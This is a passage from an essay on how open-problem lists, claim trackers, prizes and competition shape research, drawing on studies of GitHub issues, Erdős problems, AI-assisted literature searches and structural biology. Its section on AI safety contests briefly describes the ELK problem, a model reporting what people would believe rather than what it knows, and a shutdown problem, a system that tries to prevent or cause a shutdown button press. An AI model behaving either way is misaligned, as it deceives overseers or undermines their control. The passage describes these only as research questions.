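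*A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) examined 9,368 tasks labelled as suitable for newcomers in 816 popular projects and found that almost half had not been solved by newcomers. *Recommending Good First Issues in GitHub OSS Projects* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact figure as 40.9 per cent.

Later studies found a smaller role for newcomers. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025, 30 of which used the label. Newcomers proposed a change to the code for 27 per cent of the 3,300 labelled issues. Maintainers accepted 53 per cent of the 1,117 proposals, so at most about 18 per cent of the labelled issues ended with an accepted change that the study could trace to a newcomer. The studies chose their projects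 and defined newcomers differently, so this does not establish a decline since 2020. Hoshikawa and colleagues counted anyone making their first proposal to a project as a newcomer, including experienced programmers, so true beginners may do worse.

It is harder to establish how often maintainers misjudge the difficulty of a task. According to Xiao and colleagues, the 2020 study found that 31.2 per cent of newcomers failed to solve a labelled issue after several attempts. Some of those tasks were presumably too hard, but a newcomer can also run out of time or get no answer to a question. Labelled issues usually took more days to solve than ordinary ones, which could mean that they were harder than they looked or that experienced programmers left them alone.

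Maintainers also overlook tasks that newcomers could do. Xiao and colleagues trained a program to predict which issues newcomers would solve, and sent maintainers 60 unlabelled ones. The maintainers replied about 33, agreeing that 16 were suitable and rejecting 17. Newcomers solved two of the rejected issues anyway. The sample is small, but the result fits a wider pattern of unreliable advice. *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor* (Turzo, Sultana and Bosu, 2024) collected 15 recommendations to newcomers about choosing, preparing and completing tasks, and tested them mainly on 1,155 GitHub projects. Four were associated with a better chance of acceptance in most contexts, and four with a worse chance in most projects. A list-writer who grades problems by difficulty should therefore try them on a few people from the intended audience rather than rely only on an expert's guess.

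About half of the newcomers who solve a labelled issue come back. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, identified the solvers of 3,875 labelled issues. Newcomers had solved 1,020 of these, and in 524 cases the newcomer contributed again. There is no matching figure for newcomers who started on unlabelled tasks, so the label may not be the reason they came back.

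The same study looked at help from experts, defined as comments from a project's most active contributors. Newcomers were more likely to solve an issue if an expert had joined the discussion. The estimated coefficient was 0.71, which corresponds to about twice the odds in a standard logistic model. But newcomers who had solved an issue with an expert involved were less likely to contribute again. Tan and Chen's team suspected that those who managed without an expert were more able and more committed from the start. This is only a reasonable guess, because their model explained very little of the variation in who stayed.

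The result about solving is the more useful of the two for a list-writer. Typically, one expert helped by writing two comments, and half of the newcomers who got an expert's reply had it within eight and a half hours. A research problem would need more than two comments, but putting a name and an email address on an entry and answering promptly takes far less work than writing down in advance everything a stranger might ask.

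Open invitations can also bring in poor work that someone has to read. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 61.9 per cent of newcomers' proposals in the study's second year but only 42.2 per cent in its fourth. The later figure could rise to 52.8 per cent if maintainers accept every proposal still open. Maintainers also used the label less from January 2024. Two projects, the video downloader yt-dlp and the game engine Godot, cut back or stopped labelling around the time they took steps against spam. The researchers suspected that low-quality or AI-generated contributions had made the label less attractive to maintainers, but called this evidence anecdotal.

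Newcomers' descriptions of their proposals became 57 per cent longer over the same four years, but proposals with longer descriptions were no more likely to be accepted. Maintainers therefore cannot identify good proposals by how thorough they look. The formula for broadcast search leaves out the work of evaluating proposals, which grows with every extra person who responds. Listing problems whose solutions a computer can check is one way to limit this work.

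### Sorting alignment problems by discipline

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published a list of 30 questions whose answers he thought would help technical safety research but would probably require expertise from outside AI. One is which techniques for studying animal brains and behaviour would be most useful for analysing AI systems, and another is about the economics and logistics of building microchips and data centres. Unlike most technical lists, this one includes questions that a neuroscientist or an economist can recognise as suited to their skills.

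Ngo grouped the questions by purpose, such as understanding safety problems or forecasting AI, so an economist must read all 30 to find the relevant few. Most entries are only a sentence or two long and do not cover earlier attempts or what would count as an answer. One entry is just "various questions" in decision theory, logical uncertainty and game theory, which leaves the reader to find out what they are. Ngo invited readers to contact him to discuss the questions and why he thought they mattered. That way he had to provide context only to people who asked, but a stranger would have to be interested enough by one sentence to write to him.

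The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025 with support from other governments, companies and charities. *Our priority research areas* sorts the project's research questions by discipline, so readers can go straight to their own field. The institute hopes to draw on fields including cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. It warned applicants that some areas had more detail than others, mostly because of what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. As a result, the disciplines furthest from existing alignment research probably get the least context, although their members need it most.

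Sorting by discipline should bring in more applications, if people behave as they did at InnoCentive. It may do less to find the best solver, since nobody would have thought to file a toxicology problem under crystallography. The Institute partly allowed for this by also inviting proposals on questions it had not listed, and a list-writer could go further by placing the same entry under several disciplines.

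The fund also supported newcomers through the months of reading more directly than a list can. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Institute could also offer computing power and regular access to an expert with a background in alignment. A grant can pay for a physicist to spend three months learning the field. But someone must choose the physicist before the work begins, and broadcast search is useful when nobody knows whom to choose.

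It is still unclear whether the agenda drew in outsiders. The Institute's summary of the round doesn't give the number of applications or the share of awards that went to people new to alignment. The share matters more, because an established alignment group would probably have worked on similar questions with other money, while an information theorist new to the field probably would not.

In March 2026 the Institute still expected to reopen applications that summer. By August it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A cognitive scientist who finds the agenda in the meantime can still read the questions, but will need other funding for the background reading.

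## Dividing the work and recording what is solved

Researchers who use the same list may all choose the same problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether researchers who each choose sensibly might still divide their effort badly as a group.

He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model-building can reveal this particular structure, and they never find it because none of them tried the less promising method.

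Kitcher wrote p(n) for the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it. In one version of his model,

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn))

Here c is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people bring the method towards that limit. With N chemists, and limits c₁ and c₂ for the two methods, the number who should use the first method is

n = (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂) / 2k

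Take an invented case with 20 chemists, k = 0.5, and limits of 60 per cent for crystallography and 30 per cent for model-building. The best split is 11 and nine, which gives the community an 89 per cent chance of finding the structure. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance is 60 per cent. (Kitcher assumed that at most one method could work, so the two chances simply add up.)

He then replaced these chemists with selfish ones who want only the prize for finding the structure. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, each chemist's chance is p(n)/n, which falls as more chemists use the method. A chemist switches whenever the other method, with one more person on it, would give them a better chance. In the invented case they stop switching at 14 and 6, which is close to the best split, and the community's chance of success is 88 per cent.

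Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gave a similar explanation of the priority rule, the convention that credit for a result goes to whoever publishes it first, however close the others were. He treated the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes for society's benefit, and thought it suited cases where a second success adds little. This is usually true of a second proof of a theorem, but often not of a second drug trial, because the first result may be wrong.

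### Six researchers and two problems

Kitcher's chemists choose between methods, but people choosing between entries face much the same calculation. Take six researchers and two problems, A and B, of equal value. Each person working on A has a 0.5 chance of solving it, and each person on B a 0.3 chance, independently of the others. With n people on A and m on B, the expected number of solved problems is

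(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.7ᵐ)

If problem A is the only one the six people know about, they all work on it, and the expected number of problems solved is 0.98. The sixth person adds less than 0.02.

Now suppose someone lists problem B, and each researcher works on whichever problem offers more expected credit. As in Kitcher's model, expected credit is the chance that somebody solves the problem, divided by the number of people working on it.

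| People on A | People on B | Expected solutions | Credit per person on A | Credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.164 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.194 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 | 0.234 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.53 | 0.292 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.51 | 0.375 | 0.190 |

The first person to move from A to B raises their expected credit from 0.164 to 0.300, and the second from 0.194 to 0.255. A third would lower theirs from 0.234 to 0.219, so the moves stop with four people on A and two on B. Listing B therefore raises the chance that B is solved by 0.51 and lowers the chance that A is solved by less than 0.05.

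Three people on each problem would do slightly better, at 1.53, but researchers who seek credit won't keep to that split. Someone on B can gain a little by moving to A, because newcomers get an equal share of the chance of success, however little they add to it. A fourth person adds only 0.06 to the chance of solving A, while a third person adds 0.15 to the chance of solving B.

The example also depends on runners-up getting no credit. In structural biology, Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations. If late solvers of A kept 79 per cent of the credit, each of the six on A could expect about 0.43, and nobody would leave for the 0.30 available on B. The same would be true if late solvers kept any share above about 40 per cent. Citations are only part of credit, and a late proof may be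 worth less to its author than a late protein structure. Still, researchers have less reason to spread out in a field where runners-up get substantial credit, and listing a neglected problem there may achieve little.

### When a list draws a crowd

A famous list can also undo a good division of labour. Suppose four researchers have settled on A and two on B, and a celebrated mathematician publishes a list that includes only A. If this doubles the credit for solving A, one of the two people on B can expect a credit of 0.39 by switching, compared with 0.255 by staying. The other, now alone on B, can expect 0.33 by switching and 0.30 by staying. Both leave, and the expected number of solutions falls from 1.45 to 0.98, although neither problem's value has changed.

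The list raised the chance of solving A from 94 to 98 per cent but lowered the chance of solving B, which isn't on the list. Anyone who looked only at the listed problems would therefore think the list had helped. Grattan-Guinness suspected a distortion of this kind after Hilbert's lecture, and it would be just as hard to see in the record of solved Hilbert problems.

Competition can also lead people to stop working on a list. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI systems began to solve them. He said there was no longer any point. His decision fits the model, though losing interest may explain it just as well as losing credit.

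Kitcher found another way for a community to get stuck. In some kinds of research, adding people barely raises the chance of success until there are enough of them, and then the chance rises quickly. One researcher who left a popular method for such work would achieve almost nothing, so nobody leaves, even if moving five people would help everyone. His remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. Entries that take months of background reading may well have the same problem. If so, a workshop that persuades a group to keep working on the same neglected entry afterwards could do more than a list that each member reads alone.

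All these calculations assume that researchers know their chances and how many people are working on each problem. Kitcher admitted that this was an idealisation, but argued that scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead modelled research as the exploration of a landscape. Weisberg's description of the project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that the scientists learn the landscape only by exploring it. Some follow earlier explorers, while mavericks avoid ground others have covered. Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks made the followers more productive, and that a mixture of the two suited many fields.

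Both kinds of researcher can learn from a list what is unsolved. Anyone deciding between A and B also needs to know how many others have chosen each, and only a tracker can show that.

### Claims and comment threads

The simplest way to show who is working on each problem is to add a column to the list where people write their names. One reader made a spreadsheet of Nanda's 200 problems and invited people to comment on it if they were working on one, to prevent duplicated work and help them find collaborators.

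Such a column can easily be too strict. If each problem had room for only one name, two of the six researchers would work on A and B, with 0.8 expected solutions between them, and the other four would have to look elsewhere. The best split has three people on each problem. They duplicate work only if they try the same approach, so a claim is more useful if it gives the approach as well as the name.

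Claims can also become out of date. Suppose the two researchers on B write their names beside it, then give up and forget to remove them. The other four still think two people are working on B. Each expects 0.219 in credit from joining B and 0.234 from staying on A, so all four stay. Nobody is working on B, and the expected number of solutions is 0.94. If the two names were removed, one of the four would move to B and the expected number would rise to 1.18.

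People have little reason to remove their own names, since leaving a claim in place takes no effort. Under the priority rule, it may even benefit them by discouraging rivals while they think about going back to the problem. A list-writer can reduce the harm from abandoned claims by letting them lapse after a few months unless someone renews them, and by stating that a claim doesn't reserve the problem. Asking people who give up for a sentence on what they tried also helps, and they may be more willing to write it when a reminder arrives than a year later.

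Comment threads require less commitment. Thomas Bloom added them to the Erdős website in August 2025, when it had nearly 1,000 problems. That October Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and once almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, left the first comment on problem 1102, about sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. In early November he posted progress towards an answer. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him within the day that the argument worked. The thread let Tao check the argument itself, while a claim column could only have shown that someone was working on the problem.

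Threads also preserve ideas that are too small to publish. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 by combining an idea from OpenAI's GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from van Doorn and two other commenters. But threads are limited by what their participants know. Several people discussed problem 339 in its thread without realising that somebody had already published the solution.

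### Why statuses go out of date

An "open" label that was correct when a list was written becomes wrong once someone solves the problem. If mathematicians solve 5 per cent of a list's remaining open problems each year and nobody updates the list, about 40 per cent of its "open" labels will be wrong after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The people who solve the problems may never have seen the list, and its author may have moved on to other work.

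Even an active maintainer can miss a solution, so the "open" label on the Erdős website was always provisional. Sawhney and Sellke tried to find missed solutions by asking GPT-5 about every problem the site listed as open. They used the same prompt each time, giving the model the problem's page and telling it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They ran many searches in parallel, used GPT-5 again to filter the answers, and checked the references themselves.

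The searches found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial results. An outside replication would be useful because Sellke worked at OpenAI, but anyone can look up the papers the searches found.

The papers show why people had missed them:

- Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 later citations. Someone would have had to work through those citations to find the one that mattered.
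- The paper that settles problem 515, on functions of a complex variable, proves a more general result in different vocabulary. It mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
- Christian Pommerenke dealt with problem 1043 in a brief remark between two theorems in 1961. The published review of his paper overlooked it, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German.

For problem 750, GPT-5 also had to add a short deduction of its own to get from the published theorem to the partial result. A maintainer who records such a result needs to write down the deduction as well as the reference.

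Ten solutions is a small share of the hundreds of problems the site listed as open. But it is a minimum, because the searches may have missed others. Google DeepMind's later sweep of 700 entries found another eight or nine, depending on the account. Such finds also make it harder to measure what the website has achieved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only recorded proofs that were years old. Finding an old proof keeps people from wasting time on a solved problem, but it doesn't add a new solution.

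Bloom, Tao and others soon began reporting searches that found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the literature. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search is. If 5 per cent of open entries have a forgotten solution and a search finds 70 per cent of these, one failed search lowers the chance that an entry has a forgotten solution from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent (0.015/0.965). A second search with the same model would probably lower it by less, since it is likely to miss the same papers.

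Readers need to know when such a search was done and which tool was used. Otherwise, someone with a newer tool cannot tell whether searching again is worthwhile.

### Problem 333

On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to the latest AI models. Barreto wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself and that no human had solved before.

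A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said this was the second time it had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature on open problems more thoroughly.

People in the thread corrected the claim quickly, but the entry had been wrong since Bloom listed it. Little human effort was wasted, because an AI model had done most of the work. A mathematician working on the problem could have wasted three months.

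A newer risk is that AI systems may reproduce a known proof without giving its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, including exactly the proof GPT-5 had given. A new query asking for known results found Alon's paper. Anyone who gets a proof from an AI system should therefore run a separate literature search before changing a problem's status.

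### Twelve thousand records

*OpenFrontiers* gives an idea of how uncertain problem statuses are across many lists. On 10 October 2026, its corpus contained 12,151 records from 62 collections, nearly all of them mathematical. Of these records, 50.7 per cent have the label "open" and 46.0 per cent "unassessed". Only 41 have the label "solved", because the authors keep most solved problems in a separate catalogue. They also count 110 formerly open problems solved in 2026.

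Most of the unassessed records, 3,465 out of 5,591, come from the American Institute of Mathematics' workshop lists. Those lists don't include the current status of their problems, and the compilers chose not to assign one. This is less convenient for someone looking for a problem to work on, but calling them all open would have been a guess.

An "open" label in the corpus means only that the source called the problem open on a given date; the compilers did not check. They also kept duplicates to preserve each source's wording, so the 12,151 records cover fewer separate problems. A famous conjecture may appear several times, perhaps with different statuses.

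Closer checking does find errors. When the compilers rechecked an early 90-problem version of their benchmark, they moved four problems from open to solved because of results from 2026. They also dropped two supposedly new solutions, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because it had been refuted.

### Why machines should only propose a change

Nobody will recheck thousands of entries by hand every year, but a program might be able to read new papers and update the list. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) describe such a program in *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*. They built it for two catalogues that they had compiled themselves, with 1,053 problems in database research and 1,000 in AI. The program gathered papers from a bibliographic index and used a language model to match them to problems. For each problem, the model then read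 the titles and abstracts of up to eight papers. It had to label each paper as solving, refuting, advancing or merely restating the problem, or as unrelated to it, and give a supporting quotation.

The matching was useful for dividing the work. In the database catalogue alone, 72 open problems appeared to have nobody working on them. Adding the papers the program found reduced that number to 38, so nearly half of the 72 had relevant work that the catalogue didn't record. A researcher who wants an uncrowded problem would learn more from the list of 38.

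The model was much worse at deciding whether anyone had solved a problem. In 41 of about 3,400 verdicts, it classified a paper as having solved or refuted one. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru checked all 41 by hand and judged nine correct, 30 partly correct and two wrong. Even these grades overstate the model's accuracy, because eight of the nine correct verdicts were refutations that contradicted some claim in the entry without settling the problem. None of the 34 refutations settled an open problem, and only one of the seven supposed solutions answered the central question, so closing an entry after each verdict would have been a mistake in 40 of the 41 cases.

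In nine of the mistakes, a paper showed that present methods fail at some task, and the model took this as proof that the task was impossible. In six others, the paper settled only a special case of the problem. One of these papers proved a tight limit for a privacy method under restrictive mathematical conditions, but the problem's title named a case outside those conditions. AI systems writing formal proofs have made similar mistakes. During a project to check the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, they repeatedly proved a milestone only by assuming something they had not proved.

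The model's stated confidence was higher on average for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, but 41 cases are too few to choose a safe threshold. A confident verdict could also be based on bad data. The index had attached an unrelated abstract to a well-known AI paper, and the program extracted six irrelevant methods from that abstract. Because 54 problems cited the paper, those methods appeared in a draft ranking of the most widely used methods.

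Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did not let the program change the catalogue. It could only attach a suggested status to an entry, with its evidence and reasons, and it made four such suggestions. They chose this rule as a precaution, but after the audit they called it the most important part of the design. The program's mistakes were systematic, so running it again would mostly repeat them. A person who reads the quotation beside the problem, however, can often see that the quotation covers only a special case.

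Caution is also warranted because an entry wrongly marked solved is less likely to be corrected than one wrongly marked open. People stop working on a problem once it is marked solved and have little reason to look again, whereas someone who wastes time on a problem wrongly marked open has a good chance of discovering the error. Review also takes fairly little work, with 41 verdicts for more than 2,000 problems.

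The audit was limited because one author did the checking, with help from an AI model, and read abstracts rather than full papers. Nobody knows how many real solutions the program missed, because there is no list of them to check against. A stronger model reading whole papers might do considerably better, and anyone who tries this can use the same test.

Better entries would help too. Most entries in the AI catalogue ask a question without making a claim, so a paper has nothing definite to refute. Five of the eight correct refutations concerned the minority of entries that did make a claim. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had not expected this, and concluded that the person writing the entry should fix it. Researchers also cannot yet dispute a verdict on their own problem and have the correction kept when the program runs again.

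## What rewards solvers and list-writers

Solving a listed problem can take years, and few employers pay people to write problems for others to solve. Curiosity explains much of this work, but solvers and list-writers also want recognition and sometimes money. The rewards they expect influence which problems they choose and how carefully they work.

### How a list creates prestige

The fourth function Wentworth gave for publishing a problem was to create a status reward for solving it. He argued that a problem's difficulty and importance earn its solver status only if they are common knowledge, meaning that people know about them and know that others do too. Suppose a mathematician applying for a job has solved a problem that only ten specialists know to be hard. The hiring committee has to find one of the ten and take their word. If the problem was on Hilbert's list, the committee needs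 no explanation, and the mathematician could count on this before starting on the problem.

The reward is therefore larger for problems that many people can understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people can see why problem A matters, 200 can see why problem B matters, and a solver gains the same esteem from each person. Solving A brings 25 times as much prestige, even if B is ten times as valuable. The real bias toward widely understood problems is smaller, because researchers care more about the people who might hire them than about strangers. It is probably strongest in young fields, where there are few specialists to impress.

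Wentworth hoped for a method that would let people identify important problems and recognise their solutions without understanding each problem. A cash prize is a crude version of this, since anyone can see that a $1,000 problem is supposed to be harder than a $25 one.

### Cash prizes in mathematics

Erdős usually offered between $25 and $10,000 for a solution, depending on how hard and important he thought the problem was. Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 for proving that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Even someone certain to solve a $500 problem in 500 hours would earn only a dollar an hour. Some winners framed Erdős's cheque instead of cashing it, so they presumably valued the recognition more than the money.

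Clay's million dollars per problem is a weaker incentive than its size suggests, because a mathematician with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving one of the seven problems in five years could expect only $200 a year from it. The institute had other aims, such as showing the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture about three-dimensional shapes, turned the million dollars down in 2010, so the money is unlikely to have been his reason for working on the conjecture.

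### Contests in AI safety

A prize for a complete solution is of little use if nobody agrees on what a solution would look like. Organisers of AI alignment contests have therefore paid for partial ideas.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. For example, a model might predict what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the model may know this even though the picture looks normal. Training the model on answers from people who watched the footage may not make it answer honestly, because a model that reports what those people would believe scores as well as one that reports what it knows.

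ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the contest as a game. An entrant proposed a way to train the model, and ARC tried to think of a situation where it would fail. A proposal earned $5,000 if it handled all the counterexamples ARC had published, so that ARC needed a new one to defeat it. An idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if defeating it took a new idea. ARC also offered prizes for clarifying the problem, and it promised to try to answer every question in the comments, however basic.

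ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. A LessWrong moderator later wrote that they knew of no proposal that ARC had considered both new and very promising.

ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, so the prize would have paid him at least $500 an hour. He did not think his proposals were substantial progress, but he had come to understand ARC's report well enough to find fault with it. Because a board member is not a typical entrant, a better test of this aim would be how many other entrants were still working on alignment a year or two later.

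*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 in total for work on two problems. The first was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was how to design a useful system that shuts down when people press a button and does not try to prevent or cause the button press.

According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the organisers received 118 submissions and awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The judges were willing to reward understanding without a solution. Wentworth, one of the judges, thought a proposal that won $11,000 was not particularly promising, as its author recognised, but praised the author's grasp of the problem. The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and proposed a way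 around them. Ethan Perez and three co-authors won a prize for a paper in which they used language models to write 154 sets of tests for language models. The four are unlikely to have done so much work for a share of $6,000, so most of the paper's value would probably have existed without the prize.

One critic complained that the judging panel lacked a senior machine-learning researcher, and that outsiders might conclude the field could not find one who took it seriously. The organisers replied that they had not designed the contest for established researchers. A prize also adds little to a solver's reputation if the people they want to impress have never heard of the judges.

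An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and then 10 entries. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists lack of prestige and the organisers' limited time as bottlenecks. A reader commenting on the *Announcement* of the last winners suggested that some early entrants gave up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce.

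| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | 99 | 17 | about $50,000 | about $500 |
| ELK | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | about $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 | about $560 |

ELK, the contest that paid the most, drew the most entries. But it also had a detailed technical report and an organiser who offered to comment on rough outlines, so the money may not explain the number of entries.

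### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

An entrant can spend 30 hours on a contest and then return to their usual research. Persuading a scientist to move to a new topic is much more expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the cost using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls for work on particular diseases, populations or methods. These calls resemble entries on a problem list, but they come with funding.

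Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing its wording with the scientist's published abstracts. He then estimated how this similarity, the money on offer and the expected competition affected the decision to apply.

His best-known figure comes from the working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation of similarity took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. For a change of about this size, the American Council on Science and Health gives the example of a researcher who switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, keeping the same research animal and approach. The abstract of the published version has no dollar figure and describes the amount only as "substantial", so the $1 million is best taken as a rough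 guide.

The similarity of scientists' existing work to a call for applications affected whether they applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile of similarity. A list-writer with a fixed budget would therefore probably do better to look for people whose work is already close to the problem than to offer everyone a larger prize.

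Scientists have good reason to ask for so much. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. The crystallographer who won on InnoCentive did not have to move her own research into toxicology, so the slight advantage outsiders have there need not contradict this finding.

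Myers's estimate may be too high for many lists, because NIH applicants often run laboratories with staff, animals and equipment, whereas a mathematician or a doctoral student can change topics more cheaply. The extra cost may also still be worthwhile. The working paper found that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits, and the published version suggests that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But the change of direction may not last, as ACSH reports that many researchers returned to their earlier interests when the grant ended.

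### What losing a race costs

Under the priority rule, a solver also has to worry about someone else finishing first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein measured the penalty for losing such a race in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require scientists to deposit each structure in the public Protein Data Bank before publication, and the data usually stay hidden for two to six months after the deposit. If a second team deposits the same structure in that time, both teams have finished the work independently, and the order of release decides who gets priority. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

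The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations, as mentioned earlier, which left it with 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. Most of the loss came from publishing in a less prominent journal, since the difference was only 4 per cent among papers in the same journal. Losing did more harm to the careers of beginners, whose later work received 34 per cent fewer citations, than to those of experienced scientists, whose later work received 16 per cent fewer.

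Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent and the loss in citations at 59 per cent. The figures from the database were 3 per cent and 21 per cent. Some of the anxiety about sharing work in progress may therefore come from overestimating the danger, at least in this field.

Winning also helped unknown teams less. A laboratory with a high reputation that beat a little-known one received 65 per cent of the two teams' citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a high-reputation one received only 46 per cent, less than the team it had beaten. An outsider who solves a listed problem first may likewise get less credit than the priority rule implies.

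### Rushed work on promising problems

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition also makes the work worse. As a measure of each project's potential, they predicted how many citations the protein's structure would receive, using what scientists could know about the protein before starting, such as its type and the number of earlier papers on it. The database also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so they could measure quality objectively.

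Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or about 60 per cent, more likely to end in a race than projects at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, and Hill and Stein tested this explanation in several ways. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which had government funding to map a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. The quality of their structures fell less as potential rose, although the groups presumably faced the same scientific difficulties. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These results are strong evidence that competition caused much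 of the decline, though the direct measurements of quality come from a single field.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to redo the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971. Improved versions took an average of 3.1 years to appear.

### Whether a list starts more races

Many people can learn from the same open problem list which problems are promising, so a list could plausibly start more races. Hill and Stein did not study lists, and structural biologists already had a good idea of which proteins mattered. Researchers also already know which famous problems matter, so listing one probably adds few competitors. Listing an obscure problem may start a race where there was none, although a neglected problem may benefit from a second team.

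A race also does more harm when rushed work can pass as finished. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, though the accompanying explanation may still be poor. Readers could take much longer to notice that an AI safety experiment was rushed.

The counter-argument is that a list can prevent races by showing who is working on what. Structural biologists once had a similar custom. To work out a protein's structure, they first had to grow crystals of it, which might fail. A team that succeeded would announce the crystals, often in a publication, and other teams usually let that team work out the structure. Hill and Stein explain why this was sensible. Growing the crystals was uncertain, so several teams had a better chance than one. Once a team had them, the rest of the work was fairly predictable, and a second team added little except pressure to hurry.

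The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Today structural biologists keep quiet about what they are working on, and most teams that lose a race find out near the end of their projects. They could find out sooner from a public record of claims, but only if other teams were willing to fill it in.

Announcing crystals was also stronger evidence than writing a name in a spreadsheet. A list-writer who wants others to respect a claim could ask for a partial result along with it. Even then, exclusive claims suit only problems where the uncertain part comes early. Someone trying to prove a conjecture may have a promising lemma and still fail at the last step. If everyone else stopped when the lemma appeared, the other approaches would go untried.

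Reducing the advantage of finishing first is another way to slow people down. The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have publicly committed to judging a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same result. Larger or longer grants may also help. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths, and found that both larger and longer grants reduced the researchers' focus on speed. They took this as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. A list-writer worried about hurried work might therefore prefer grants to a prize for the first solution.

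### Who gets credit for writing the problem

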